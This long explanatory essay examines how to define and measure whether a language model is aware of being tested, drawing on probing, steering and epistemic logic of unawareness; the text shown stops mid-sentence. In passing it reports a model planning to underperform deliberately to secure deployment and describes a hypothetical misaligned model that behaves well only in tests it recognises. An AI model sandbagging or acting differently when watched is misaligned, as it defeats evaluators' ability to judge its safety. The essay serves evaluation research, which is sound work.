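# Defining what an AI model is aware of from its internal representations

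## What it means to ask what a model is aware of

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes many intermediate numbers to produce each word. Researchers with access to those numbers can try to work out what information the model is using, including information that never appears in its reply. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, has drawn particular attention. Companies and governments use tests to judge whether a model is safe to release, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

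Suppose a student revising for a biology exam pastes a question into a chat window about which part of a cell makes most of its ATP, with four options labeled A to D. She only wants the answer, but her question looks exactly like an item from MMLU, a benchmark that tests models with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. If an evaluator sent the same input, the model would compute the same numbers. So we can't use the sender's purpose to determine whether the model takes the question for a test.

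### Four states the model might be in

With regard to "I am being tested", the model that reads the student's question may be in any of these states:

- It never considers the matter. The question calls up mitochondria, and the model answers.
- It considers whether this is a test and concludes that it is not, perhaps because the student left a typing error in.
- It considers the matter and remains unsure.
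- It concludes that this is a test, perhaps because it recalls the item from a published benchmark.

"The model is unaware of being tested" naturally describes a model that never considered whether it was being tested, but many people would also say it of a model that considered this and concluded that it wasn't. In the second case, the model's answer may depend on its conclusion, and a small change, such as tidier formatting, might reverse both. A model that never considered the question has no conclusion for its answer to depend on. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, uses "unaware" only in the narrower sense, where the proposition is missing from the agent's *awareness set*, which contains everything the agent takes into account. An agent that disbelieves or doubts a proposition is still aware of it in this sense.

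Some of these states have left written evidence in *reasoning traces*, the working text that many current models write before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reproduces a trace in which OpenAI's o3 model, given tasks that made no sense, was unsure whether it was being tested: "Possibly this is a clue for a policy test." *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) includes a trace in which Claude 3.7 planned to answer biology questions incorrectly because a document had told it that a high score would prevent its deployment. It then wrote that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers.

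Models can also remain unsure whether they are being tested after being told that they are not. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still assigned a 15 to 55 percent probability to being evaluated after the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) told them they were in real use. These figures could reflect uncertainty on each prompt. If they are averages over many prompts, they could also reflect certainty of a test on some prompts and certainty of no test on others.

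The proposition must also be specified carefully, because a model can correctly recognize the student's text as a test question without believing that it is itself being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) counted remarks of these two kinds separately in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B on several datasets and had a second language model read its traces. On MMLU, 34.5 percent of traces said that the prompt looked like a test question, and none said that somebody meant to evaluate the model. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, 0.5 percent mentioned a test question and 14 percent an intent to evaluate. On WildChat, a dataset of messages from real users, the figures were 7.5 and 9.5 percent respectively. The student's case is therefore plausible, though some WildChat users were themselves trying to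 trick a model, which blurs the line between use and test.

Verbs such as "consider" and "conclude" are shorthand here and don't imply conscious experience. Bengio and colleagues define the related capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and state that they assume nothing about sentience. Kovařík and colleagues require only that a system behave as if it were reasoning about its circumstances. Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (what it feels like to be in a state) from access consciousness (the availability of a state's content for reasoning, speech and action). Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, prefer the term "awareness" for machines even to "access consciousness", because the latter still suggests a subject to whom the information is available. They also distinguish awareness as a standing capacity, which their method evaluates,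 from awareness as a state at a given moment. The student's question is about the state, specifically what the model took into account while it answered her.

### What researchers can read and change

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then passes the sequence of tokens through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. At each layer and each token position, the model computes a vector called an *activation*, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. The layers also move information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last token of the student's message can carry information about the whole message.

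A *linear probe* tests whether a particular piece of information is there. The researcher collects activations with known labels and fits a weighted sum of their entries that predicts the label, while the network itself stays fixed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, use an especially simple recipe that goes back to earlier work. They take 16 pairs of prompts, alike except that one member contains "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At a chosen layer they subtract the evaluator activation from the user activation within each pair, average the 16 differences, and rescale the result to length one. Call that direction *v*. The score of a new prompt *x* with last-token activation *a*(*x*) is then

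*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *v*,

which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. High scores mean real use in their convention; in the example below the sign is reversed, so that high scores mean a test.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the *AUROC*, or AUC: the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Take five prompts with invented scores:

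| Prompt | Sender | Probe score | Did the model take it for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark item on law | Evaluator | 0.9 | Yes |
| Benchmark item on physics | Evaluator | 0.7 | Yes |
| The student's pasted question | Real user | 0.6 | Yes |
| Benchmark item on history | Evaluator | 0.4 | Yes |
| Request for a birthday poem | Real user | 0.2 | No |

If the label is the sender, there are three positive cases and two negative ones, which makes six pairs. The probe ranks five of them correctly but scores the student's question (0.6) above the history item (0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the label is instead the model's own recognition (the last column), there are four positives and one negative, the probe ranks all four pairs correctly, and the AUROC is 1. The probe and the activations are the same in both cases, but the student's question, which counted as a mistake under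 the first label, now counts as a success.

In practice, nobody can fill in the last column by inspection. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the source of a prompt does not show whether the model recognised it as a test, and that asking the model changes the input. The question introduces the idea of a test even if the model had not represented it before. Most studies label prompts by their source instead. An AUROC computed from those labels measures how well activations separate two kinds of text, which may or may not match how the model classifies them.

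A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Researchers test for this by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes. Heidari and colleagues scale their direction *v* to the average length of an activation, multiply it by a strength between −1 and 1, and add the result to the residual stream. If steering towards "evaluator" makes the model treat the student's question as a test, the direction has some influence on behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product of the text, or the steering may have been too weak or at the wrong layer. Steering too strongly damages the output generally; one of their models returned empty replies at some settings.

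Reading a model's reasoning trace requires no access to its activations. A model that writes "this looks like a benchmark" in its trace displays *verbalized* evaluation awareness. The absence of such a statement doesn't rule out any of the four states, because a model can register something without writing it down.

### Why evaluators care

A safety test is worth running only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use. Kovařík and colleagues call this the crucial assumption behind all evaluation. They illustrate its failure with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them.

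They also give a numerical example of the danger. A company runs a coding model on 1,000 tests before releasing it for 10,000 tasks. Before testing, it thinks the model is equally likely to be aligned, and try to write secure code, or misaligned, and prefer to plant vulnerabilities. If a misaligned model planted a vulnerability in 1 percent of tasks, chosen at random, its chance of getting through all the tests undetected would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.00004. A clean record would therefore bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognised every test and behaved well in each would be as certain to pass as an aligned one, so a clean record would be no evidence either way and the odds would remain even.

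The same arithmetic applies if the misaligned model recognised only some of the tests. If it recognised 900 and behaved well in those, only the other 100 could expose it. It would pass all 100 with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37, so after a clean record the company should still put the chance of misalignment at roughly 27 percent. How much the record should reassure the company depends heavily on how many tests the model recognised, and the record does not include that number.

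An evaluator also cannot assume that recognizing a test makes a model look better than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave worse when it detects a simulation, because nothing real is at stake, or may underperform to hide an ability.

Recognition does not always spoil a test, however. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test remains representative. For example, a model that takes the pasted biology question for a benchmark item will do so whether an evaluator or a student sends it. A test is spoiled when the model acts on a cue that is present in testing but absent in real use.

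### Where the idea came from

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) called a model *situationally aware* if it knows in detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and holds this as knowledge about itself. They credit earlier writing by Richard Ngo and colleagues and by Ajeya Cotra. To explain the last condition, they imagine Brad Pitt with amnesia, reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He knows the fact but doesn't act on it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could recognise a benchmark item without concluding that it is being tested, and it would then have no reason to treat the test as applying to itself. Berglund and colleagues feared that if a model did draw that conclusion, safety tests could fail without anyone noticing.

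They judged that models at the level of GPT-3 had at best a weak form of this awareness, so they tested a component of it. They trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots ("Pangolin answers in German") without any examples of the behaviour, then checked whether the models could behave as described. The models succeeded only when the training text included many paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. In the same way, a model could learn about a safety test from its training data and use that information the first time it is given the test.

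In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, during a retrieval task, had suggested that someone might have planted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The same year Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, the model has to identify whether short text excerpts come from testing or deployment. Heidari and colleagues credit the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which used 1,000 transcripts to build a benchmark for this ability alone.

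The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists among the previous year's main developments that models more often distinguish tests from real deployment. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. It adds that research into what causes this ability and whether it can be prevented is at an early stage.

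Later that year, Li and colleagues measured the ability in 12 models. They asked each model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and obtained AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. They define evaluation awareness as a capability and explicitly exclude a model's propensity to consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Their scores therefore measure only how well a model sorts transcripts when asked. The student never asked, so even a model that would score 0.89 may have answered her without considering whether it was being tested.

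## Awareness sets in epistemic logic

The standard models of epistemic logic describe an agent by a set of states, each a way the world might be, and by which of those states the agent considers possible. The agent knows whatever is true in all the states it considers possible. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* reviews the problem that such an agent knows every tautology and every logical consequence of what it knows. Under these models, a novice investor who has never heard of price-earnings ratios would still know that a share's price-earnings ratio either is or is not above 20.

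Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. They wanted logics for people or machines with limited reasoning. Their longer 1988 paper contains the structure that most later researchers build on or dispute.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

An awareness structure, as Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, set it out, has four parts:

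- a set of states;
- an interpretation, which gives each primitive proposition (one that the logic does not break into parts) a truth value at each state;
- an accessibility relation for each agent, which links state *s* to state *s*′ if the agent at *s* considers *s*′ possible;
- a function A for each agent, where A(*s*) is the set of formulas the agent is aware of at *s*.

At *s* the agent *implicitly knows* a formula φ, written Kφ, if φ is true at every state it considers possible there. It *explicitly knows* φ, written Xφ, if it implicitly knows φ and φ also belongs to A(*s*). With Aφ for "the agent is aware of φ", this gives

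Xφ ⇔ Kφ ∧ Aφ.

The student's biology question makes a small example. Let *p* be "I am being tested" and *q* be "mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP". There are two states, *test* and *use*. *q* is true in both, and *p* is true only in *test*. A student sent the question, so the actual state is *use*. Suppose *q* is in A(*use*) throughout. The model's possible attitudes to *p* then look like this:

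| Attitude to *p* | States it considers possible at *use* | Is *p* in A(*use*)? | Implicitly | Explicitly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never considers it, though its information settles it | *use* | No | Not a test | Nothing about *p* |
| Never considers it, and its information leaves it open | *test*, *use* | No | Nothing about *p* | Nothing about *p* |
| Concludes that this is not a test | *use* | Yes | Not a test | Not a test |
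| Is unsure | *test*, *use* | Yes | Neither *p* nor not-*p* | Neither *p* nor not-*p* |
| Concludes, wrongly, that this is a test | *test* | Yes | A test | A test |

In the last row K stands for belief, since nobody can know something false. A model that never considers whether it is being tested can have exactly the same accessibility relation as one that has concluded it is not, or as one that is unsure, differing only in A. The structure also removes logical omniscience. If A(*use*) contains *q* and nothing else, the model explicitly knows *q* but does not explicitly know "*q* or *p*", although this follows from *q*.

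### Restrictions on the awareness set

In the general definition, A(*s*) may be any set of formulas. Fagin and Halpern left this open deliberately, because "aware of φ" might mean that the agent is familiar with every primitive proposition in φ, or that it can compute the truth of φ within a certain time. Different readings suit different restrictions on A(*s*), three of which are common, and a set measured in a network is not guaranteed to satisfy any of them.

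*Symmetry* requires that an agent is aware of φ exactly when it is aware of not-φ, so an agent that has ruled out being tested still counts as aware of that possibility. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, notes that symmetry helps to separate unawareness from assigning a probability of zero, since an agent that assigns *p* probability zero assigns not-*p* probability one and is aware of both.

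Awareness is *generated by primitive propositions* if an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every primitive proposition in it. A list of the primitive propositions an agent is aware of then determines every formula it is aware of. For example, a model aware of *p* and *q* is also aware of "*p* and *q*", of "if *q* then not *p*", and of "the student knows that *p*". The condition is suitable when awareness means familiarity with concepts, but not when it means computing power, since an agent may be able to process each of a thousand propositions and still fail on a formula that combines them all.

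This restriction also means that an agent cannot explicitly know that it is unaware of *p*. To know this, it would have to be aware of the formula "I am unaware of *p*", which contains *p*, so it would be aware of *p* after all. In this sense, a model that wrote "I am not aware of being tested" would disprove its own statement by writing it.

People know that there are things they are unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a physician who refers a patient to an oncologist because the oncologist will be aware of helpful facts that the physician is not aware of. The physician could not name one of these facts without becoming aware of it. To express this kind of knowledge, Halpern and Rêgo add quantifiers to the logic, so that an agent can explicitly know that there is some formula it is unaware of without knowing this of any particular formula. The extended logic still could not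 represent an agent who is uncertain whether there is anything it is unaware of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) revised the models to allow for that.

Finally, agents *know what they are aware of* if A is the same at *s* and at every state the agent considers possible from *s*. An agent that meets this restriction cannot be unsure which of two states it is in if its awareness differs between them. Suppose that the thought of a test occurs to a model in *use* but never in *test*, perhaps because the tests are very well disguised. If the model knew what it was aware of, then once it had the thought, it could infer that it was in *use*.

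### The impossibility theorem

Economists also wanted to model unawareness, for instance in traders who overlook a risk, but they usually work with *events* instead of formulas. An event is a set of states, so "being tested" is the set of all states in which the agent is being tested. Knowledge is an operator on events, and K(*E*) is the set of states at which the agent knows *E*. Here K means the knowledge an agent actually has in mind, written X in the previous notation. U(*E*) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of *E*, Ω is the set of all states, and ¬ takes the complement of a set.

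Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that four reasonable-looking conditions cannot hold together in such a model unless the agent is aware of everything:

- *Plausibility*: if the agent is unaware of *E*, it does not know *E*, and it does not know that it does not know *E*.
- *KU-introspection*: the agent never knows that it is unaware of *E*, so K(U(*E*)) = ∅.
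- *AU-introspection*: if the agent is unaware of *E*, it is unaware of being unaware of *E*, so U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)).
- *Necessitation*: the agent always knows the trivial event that some state or other obtains, so K(Ω) = Ω.

The proof takes one line for each condition:

U(*E*) ⊆ U(U(*E*)), by AU-introspection;

U(U(*E*)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(*E*))), by plausibility, applied to the event U(*E*);

¬K(¬K(U(*E*))) = ¬K(Ω), because KU-introspection makes K(U(*E*)) empty and its complement Ω;

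¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

So U(*E*) is empty, which means there is no state at which the agent is unaware of *E*. This holds for every event *E*, so the agent is never unaware of any event.

The third step causes the problem. By KU-introspection, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of *E*" is true in every state. A state-space model treats an event as just a set of states, so this fact about the agent's mind is the same event as "it is raining or it is not". By necessitation, the agent then knows this fact. But an agent unaware of *E* should know nothing about its own unawareness of *E*.

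Weakening necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues also proved a version of the result that requires the agent to know the trivial event only at states where it knows something. In that version, an agent that knows or is aware of any event is aware of every event.

### Ways around the theorem

Fagin and Halpern's structure avoids this problem because its awareness function applies to formulas. Two formulas can be true in exactly the same states while only one is in A(*s*). The agent can therefore know that it is either raining or not raining without explicitly knowing anything about its own unawareness.

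*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) keeps events but replaces the single state space with several, which differ in how much they can express. Projections map each state in a richer space to its description in a poorer one. *Awareness Logic* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2020) describes a richer space as having a larger vocabulary. In the student's case, the richer space contains the states *test* and *use*, and both project to a single state in the poorer space, where *q* is true and *p* has no truth value. A model that never considers whether it is being tested is in the state *use*, but the only state it considers possible is the one in the poorer space.

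The third step of the proof now fails because the negation of an event contains only states rich enough to express that event. The event "the model does not know that it is unaware of being tested" therefore contains *test* and *use* but not the lower state, which is the only state the model considers possible. So the model does not know this event, as intended. It still knows every trivial event that it has the vocabulary to express.

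In this design, agents can also reason about each other's unawareness. Belardinelli and Rendsvig adapt an example about the sale of a firm whose value depends on an innovation and a lawsuit. The owner is aware of both but doesn't know whether either will happen. The owner also thinks it possible that the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit.

The two approaches are closely related. In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo proved that any several-space structure can be translated into an awareness structure in which awareness is generated by primitive propositions. A formula that is defined at a state keeps its truth value there, provided that "knows" is read as "explicitly knows". Awareness structures of this kind can be translated in the other direction if agents also know what they are aware of. Halpern and Rêgo attribute the difference between several-space models and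 ordinary epistemic logic to the third truth value, "undefined".

The translation preserves only explicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Rendsvig observe that a several-space model cannot represent what an unaware agent implicitly knows, because such an agent has no range of possibilities in the richer space. The first two rows of the table above would therefore merge. The lost distinction matters for a neural network, since its activations may carry enough information to establish whether it is being tested even if it is unaware of the question. Belardinelli and Rendsvig's own version restores the distinction by representing uncertainty and unawareness separately.

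Heifetz and colleagues also follow an earlier tradition of defining awareness through knowledge, in which an agent is aware of *E* if it knows *E* or knows that it does not know *E*. Holliday objects that this misclassifies overconfident agents. His example is an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is a fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he believes he does know. By the definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability even though he is confident of it. Likewise, a model that confidently mistakes the student for an evaluator would count as unaware of being tested. Researchers measuring evaluation awareness have good reason to avoid this definition, since such false alarms are among the cases they need to measure.

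#### Does the theorem rule out a single state space?

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that it does not. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe. Others only represent what the agent considers possible, and there is no reason for the conditions on unawareness to hold in those states. The proof, however, requires the conditions to hold in every state.

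They give a model with states 1 to 4, of which only state 1 represents a real situation. At state 1 the agent considers all four states possible and is aware only of events that contain all of states 2, 3 and 4 or none of them. It is therefore unaware of the event {2}, and all the conditions hold at state 1. But at state 3 the agent considers only state 3 possible and knows that it is unaware of {2}, which violates KU-introspection. State 3 must be in the model because the agent at state 1 must not know that it does not know that it is unaware of {2}.

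Fritz and Lederman present another impossibility result, whose conditions need to hold only at the real state. Suppose awareness is symmetric, and awareness of "*E* and *F*" always brings awareness of *F*. Let the agent be aware of some event *E*. Since *E* is the same set as *E* ∩ Ω, the agent is aware of Ω, and by symmetry of ∅. But ∅ is the same set as ∅ ∩ *F* for any *F*, so the agent is aware of every *F*. They conclude that the condition on conjunctions must be rejected. The condition is convincing for sentences, which have parts, but a set of states does not have parts in that sense and can be described as a conjunction in endlessly many ways.

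Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, gives up necessitation instead. In this model, an agent does not know the trivial event Ω in any state where it is unaware of something. This blocks the proof, but it has the strange consequence that an agent can know much more specific events without knowing Ω.

### Attending, conceiving and processing

Part of the disagreement over these conditions comes from the word "aware" itself, for which Fritz and Lederman distinguish three meanings.

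Being aware of a proposition can mean *attending* to it. In the Sherlock Holmes story that this literature often cites, Inspector Gregory does not notice that a dog did nothing in the night until Holmes mentions it. Gregory understands the remark at once because he already had all the concepts he needed and just had not thought about the matter.

Being able to *conceive* of a proposition means having the concepts needed to entertain it. Someone with no concept of a black hole cannot wonder whether one is nearby, no matter what they pay attention to.

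An agent may be able to *process* a proposition, for instance to work out whether it is true within some limit of time or memory. Gregory could not do this with an enormously long formula built from "the dog did nothing", "not" and "and", although he can conceive of everything in it. Being able to process a proposition is also different from having processed it on a particular occasion, since an agent may have the ability for years without using it.

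For a current chat model, these meanings of awareness give different answers about the student's question. A model that can discuss benchmarks when asked has the concepts for "I am being tested", so the proposition is always in its awareness set in the conceiving sense. Li and colleagues had models sort transcripts, and the resulting scores come closest to measuring an ability to process. Neither the model's concepts nor this ability changes from one message to the next. Awareness in the sense of attending, or of having processed, depends on what the model took into account while it answered this prompt.

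The choice of meaning also determines which conditions are believable. The Plausibility condition implies that an agent is aware of whatever it knows. Fritz and Lederman reject this when awareness means attention, because readers know that the universe contains more than four stars, but few were attending to the number of stars before they read this sentence. Similarly, a model could have information that amounts to knowing it is being tested without attending to it.

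### Why asking adds the proposition

The example of the stars works because readers cannot understand a sentence about the number of stars without attending to that number. Holmes's remark affects Gregory in the same way. Asking an agent whether *p*, or telling it that *p*, brings *p* to its attention if it has the concepts to understand what was said. By symmetry, telling it that not-*p* has the same effect. A system prompt that tells a model it is in real use therefore adds the possibility of a test to the model's awareness set, if it was not there already.

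The simplest way to represent a question about *p* in an awareness structure is to add *p* to A(*s*) and leave the accessibility relation unchanged. When the model that never considered whether it was being tested, although its information settled the matter, is asked, it gains *p* in its awareness set and explicitly knows that this is not a test. It is then identical to the model that had reached this conclusion before anyone asked, and both will answer "no". Likewise, a model that had not considered the question and whose information left it open becomes identical to the one that had considered it and was unsure. The answer can therefore show what the model's information implies about *p*, but not whether *p* was in its awareness set before the question.

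Real questions may also change which states the agent considers possible. Evaluators probably ask more often than students do whether a model is being tested, so the question is some evidence of a test. Rathke describes a related proposal by the economist Jing Li, in which learning one thing makes someone aware of others. For example, someone who hears that Bob has died also becomes aware that there was a Bob, and that there may have been an accident or an illness.

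An evaluator could ask whether there is anything relevant that the model has not considered, without naming the proposition. Like the physician, the model could truthfully answer that there probably is. But it could not specify what, so the answer would not show whether testing was among the things it had missed.

### Where the awareness function comes from

None of this is an obstacle for a logician, who writes down A when building the model. Halpern and Pucella stress that an awareness structure is the modeller's view of the situation. If the agent is unaware of *p*, *p* does not appear in the agent's view of the situation. They add that anyone who uses such a structure in practice must explain where the awareness function comes from.

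The logic puts hardly any limit on what an awareness function A can explain. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite set of formulas there is an awareness structure in which the agent knows exactly those formulas. In the construction, the agent considers no state possible, so every formula is trivially true in all the states it considers possible, and A alone determines what it knows. If the agent must consider at least one state possible, the result still holds as long as the chosen formulas could all be true together. An observer with a list of what a system seems to know can therefore nearly always find a function A that fits the list, and the fit is no evidence that anything in the system corresponds to A.

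Some logics derive awareness instead of specifying it directly. Lorini and Song (2022) compute an agent's awareness from its belief base, which is its stored beliefs. Halpern and Pucella discuss agents that use one algorithm to check whether they are aware of a formula and another to check whether it is true in all the states they consider possible. Holliday suggests testing whether an agent is aware of an event by checking its awareness of each sentence that expresses the event, but he assumes that a test for sentences is already available. In each case the modeller still has to supply the belief base, the algorithm or the test. To apply any of these logics to a neural network, somebody must first say which physical facts about the network make "I am being tested" a member of A(*s*).

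## Four definitions of a network's awareness set

Researchers could define a network's awareness set in at least four ways, each based on something they can measure. "I am being tested" might belong to the set if a decoder can recover the proposition from the activations, if the state that encodes it influences the output, if that state is available for report and many other computations, or if the model, when asked, judges better than chance whether the proposition is true. These definitions give different results for the student's biology question.

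This section uses notation from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), which divides a network at one point into two parts. The upstream part turns an input *x* into an activation vector *h*(*x*), such as the residual stream at one layer and token position. The downstream part, *F*, turns *h*(*x*) into the output *F*(*h*(*x*)). *A*(*x*) is the network's awareness set while it processes *x*, and *p* is still "I am being tested". The formulas, proofs and toy networks below are original to this comparison unless a source is cited.

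### Decodability

The decodability definition needs a set *X* of labelled inputs and a family *G* of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes:

A proposition *p* is in the awareness set *A* if and only if some decoder *g* in *G* predicts from *h*(*x*) whether *p* is true, with an error below a fixed limit on new inputs from *X*.

Harding uses nearly the same formula to define when activations bear information about a property. Her reason comes from information theory. The mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations is

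*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error puts a ceiling on the remaining uncertainty, so a successful probe guarantees at least a certain amount of information.

Informational theories of representation lend philosophical support to this definition. Fred Dretske held that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this idea to Othello-GPT, a language model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes on its activations identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But Goldstein and Levinstein, like Harding, treat information as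 one of several conditions on representation. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

Decodability is also a flawed definition of an awareness set because it does not apply to a single state. Harding points out that a single activation vector has no mutual information with anything, because it is a constant. It is informative only as part of a pattern of activations, and relative to some way of decoding that pattern. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) likewise notes that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. If a probe separates tests from real use with 95 percent accuracy over 1,000 prompts, that accuracy describes the prompts as a group. Yet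 the formula then puts *p* in the awareness set for every one of them, including the request for a birthday poem.

The obvious repair is to look at the probe's score on the one input of interest and to count *p* as present if the score passes a threshold *t*:

*p* ∈ A(*x*) ⇔ *g*(*h*(*x*)) > *t*,

where *g*(*h*(*x*)) is the probability that the probe assigns to a test. The probability it assigns to not-*p* is 1 − *g*(*h*(*x*)). With *t* = 0.5, and leaving ties aside, *p* is therefore in the set exactly when not-*p* is out. If the student's question scores 0.6, the model counts as aware that it might be tested and unaware that it might not be. For a birthday poem that scores 0.2, the reverse holds. A higher threshold excludes both propositions when the score is near 0.5, and a lower one admits both, but a sufficiently confident score still admits one without the other. Symmetry, the restriction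 that an agent is aware of a proposition exactly when it is aware of its negation, fails in each case.

Such a probe measures something closer to belief than to awareness. Even as a measure of belief it is incomplete, because a network may represent a proposition without endorsing it. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a person who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant. The imagining is not defective just because it is false, as a belief would be. A model that writes a story about an AI in a safety test must represent such a test, and its awareness set should include that possibility whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

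Harding also defines the information a single vector carries relative to a probe as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, which is high when the prediction is confident in either direction. She doesn't intend this as a measure of awareness, but using it as one would restore symmetry, since scores of 0.95 and 0.05 have the same entropy, about 0.29 bits. However, a score of 0.5 has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, so a model that considered a question and remained unsure would count as unaware of it. The measure would also count a model as aware of a question it never considered if the probe could confidently predict the answer from its activations.

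### What a probe for awareness would have to contrast

The problem with these probes is their training labels, which distinguish tests from real use. A probe for awareness would have to distinguish inputs that raise the question of whether the model is being tested, whatever the answer, from inputs that do not.

Suppose that a network stores the two things in separate coordinates. The first is 1 if the question has arisen and 0 if it has not. The second is +1 for a verdict of real use, −1 for a verdict of a test, and 0 for no verdict. Heidari and colleagues, whose recipe subtracts activations for "You are talking to an AI evaluator" from activations for "You are talking to a real user", would then find this:

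(1, +1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2).

Both sentences raise the question, so the coordinate that records whether it has come up cancels out. Rescaled to length one, the direction is (0, 1). A model that is unsure has state (1, 0) and a model that never considered the question has state (0, 0), so both score 0. The direction (1, 0) detects awareness in this toy network, but the recipe cannot find it from pairs chosen this way.

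Better pairs are hard to build. Sentences that raise the question usually contain words such as "test" or "evaluator", and a probe could learn to detect those words. Prompts that raise the question without mentioning it would avoid this problem, but someone would first have to know which prompts made the model aware of the question, and the probe was supposed to find that out.

### Combined propositions

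Epistemic logicians often assume that awareness is generated by primitive propositions, so that an agent aware of *p* and of *r* is aware of every formula built from them. Linear decodability does not have this property. Let *r* be "the message contains a typing error", and suppose the activations are just two numbers, the truth values of *p* and *r*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe can read off each value, and it can read off "*p* and *r*" by checking whether their sum exceeds 1.5. But it cannot read off "exactly one of *p* and *r* is true" (XOR).

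A linear probe computes *w*₁*p* + *w*₂*r* + *b* and answers "yes" if the result is positive. For XOR it must answer "yes" to (1, 0) and (0, 1):

*w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0.

It must answer "no" to (0, 0) and (1, 1):

*b* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0.

These conclusions contradict each other, so no such probe exists. The case (1, 0) outranks (0, 0) only if *w*₁ is positive, and (0, 1) outranks (1, 1) only if *w*₁ is negative. The same holds for *w*₂ and the remaining two pairs. So if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level, whatever the weights.

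The opposite failure is also possible. A network might store only one number, which records whether exactly one of *p* and *r* is true. If *p* and *r* are independent and each is true half the time, this number gives no information about either one alone. The awareness set would then contain the combination but neither *p* nor *r*.

A researcher could avoid both problems by decoding only primitive propositions and then adding every formula built from them, but the activations do not show which propositions are primitive. A researcher who treats *r* and the XOR of *p* and *r* as primitive can define *p* as "exactly one of these two is true". Membership in the set would then depend partly on which propositions the researcher chooses as primitive. It also depends on the layer, because a later layer may compute the XOR and store it in a separate coordinate, where a linear probe can find it.

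### Decoders without limits

Allowing more powerful decoders solves the XOR problem, since even a small non-linear probe can compute XOR from two numbers. However, it lets in almost everything else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved this for BERT, an earlier language model, with a short argument. Assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. This is a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. An ideal decoder can then work back from the activations to the sentence *S*, so for any property *T*

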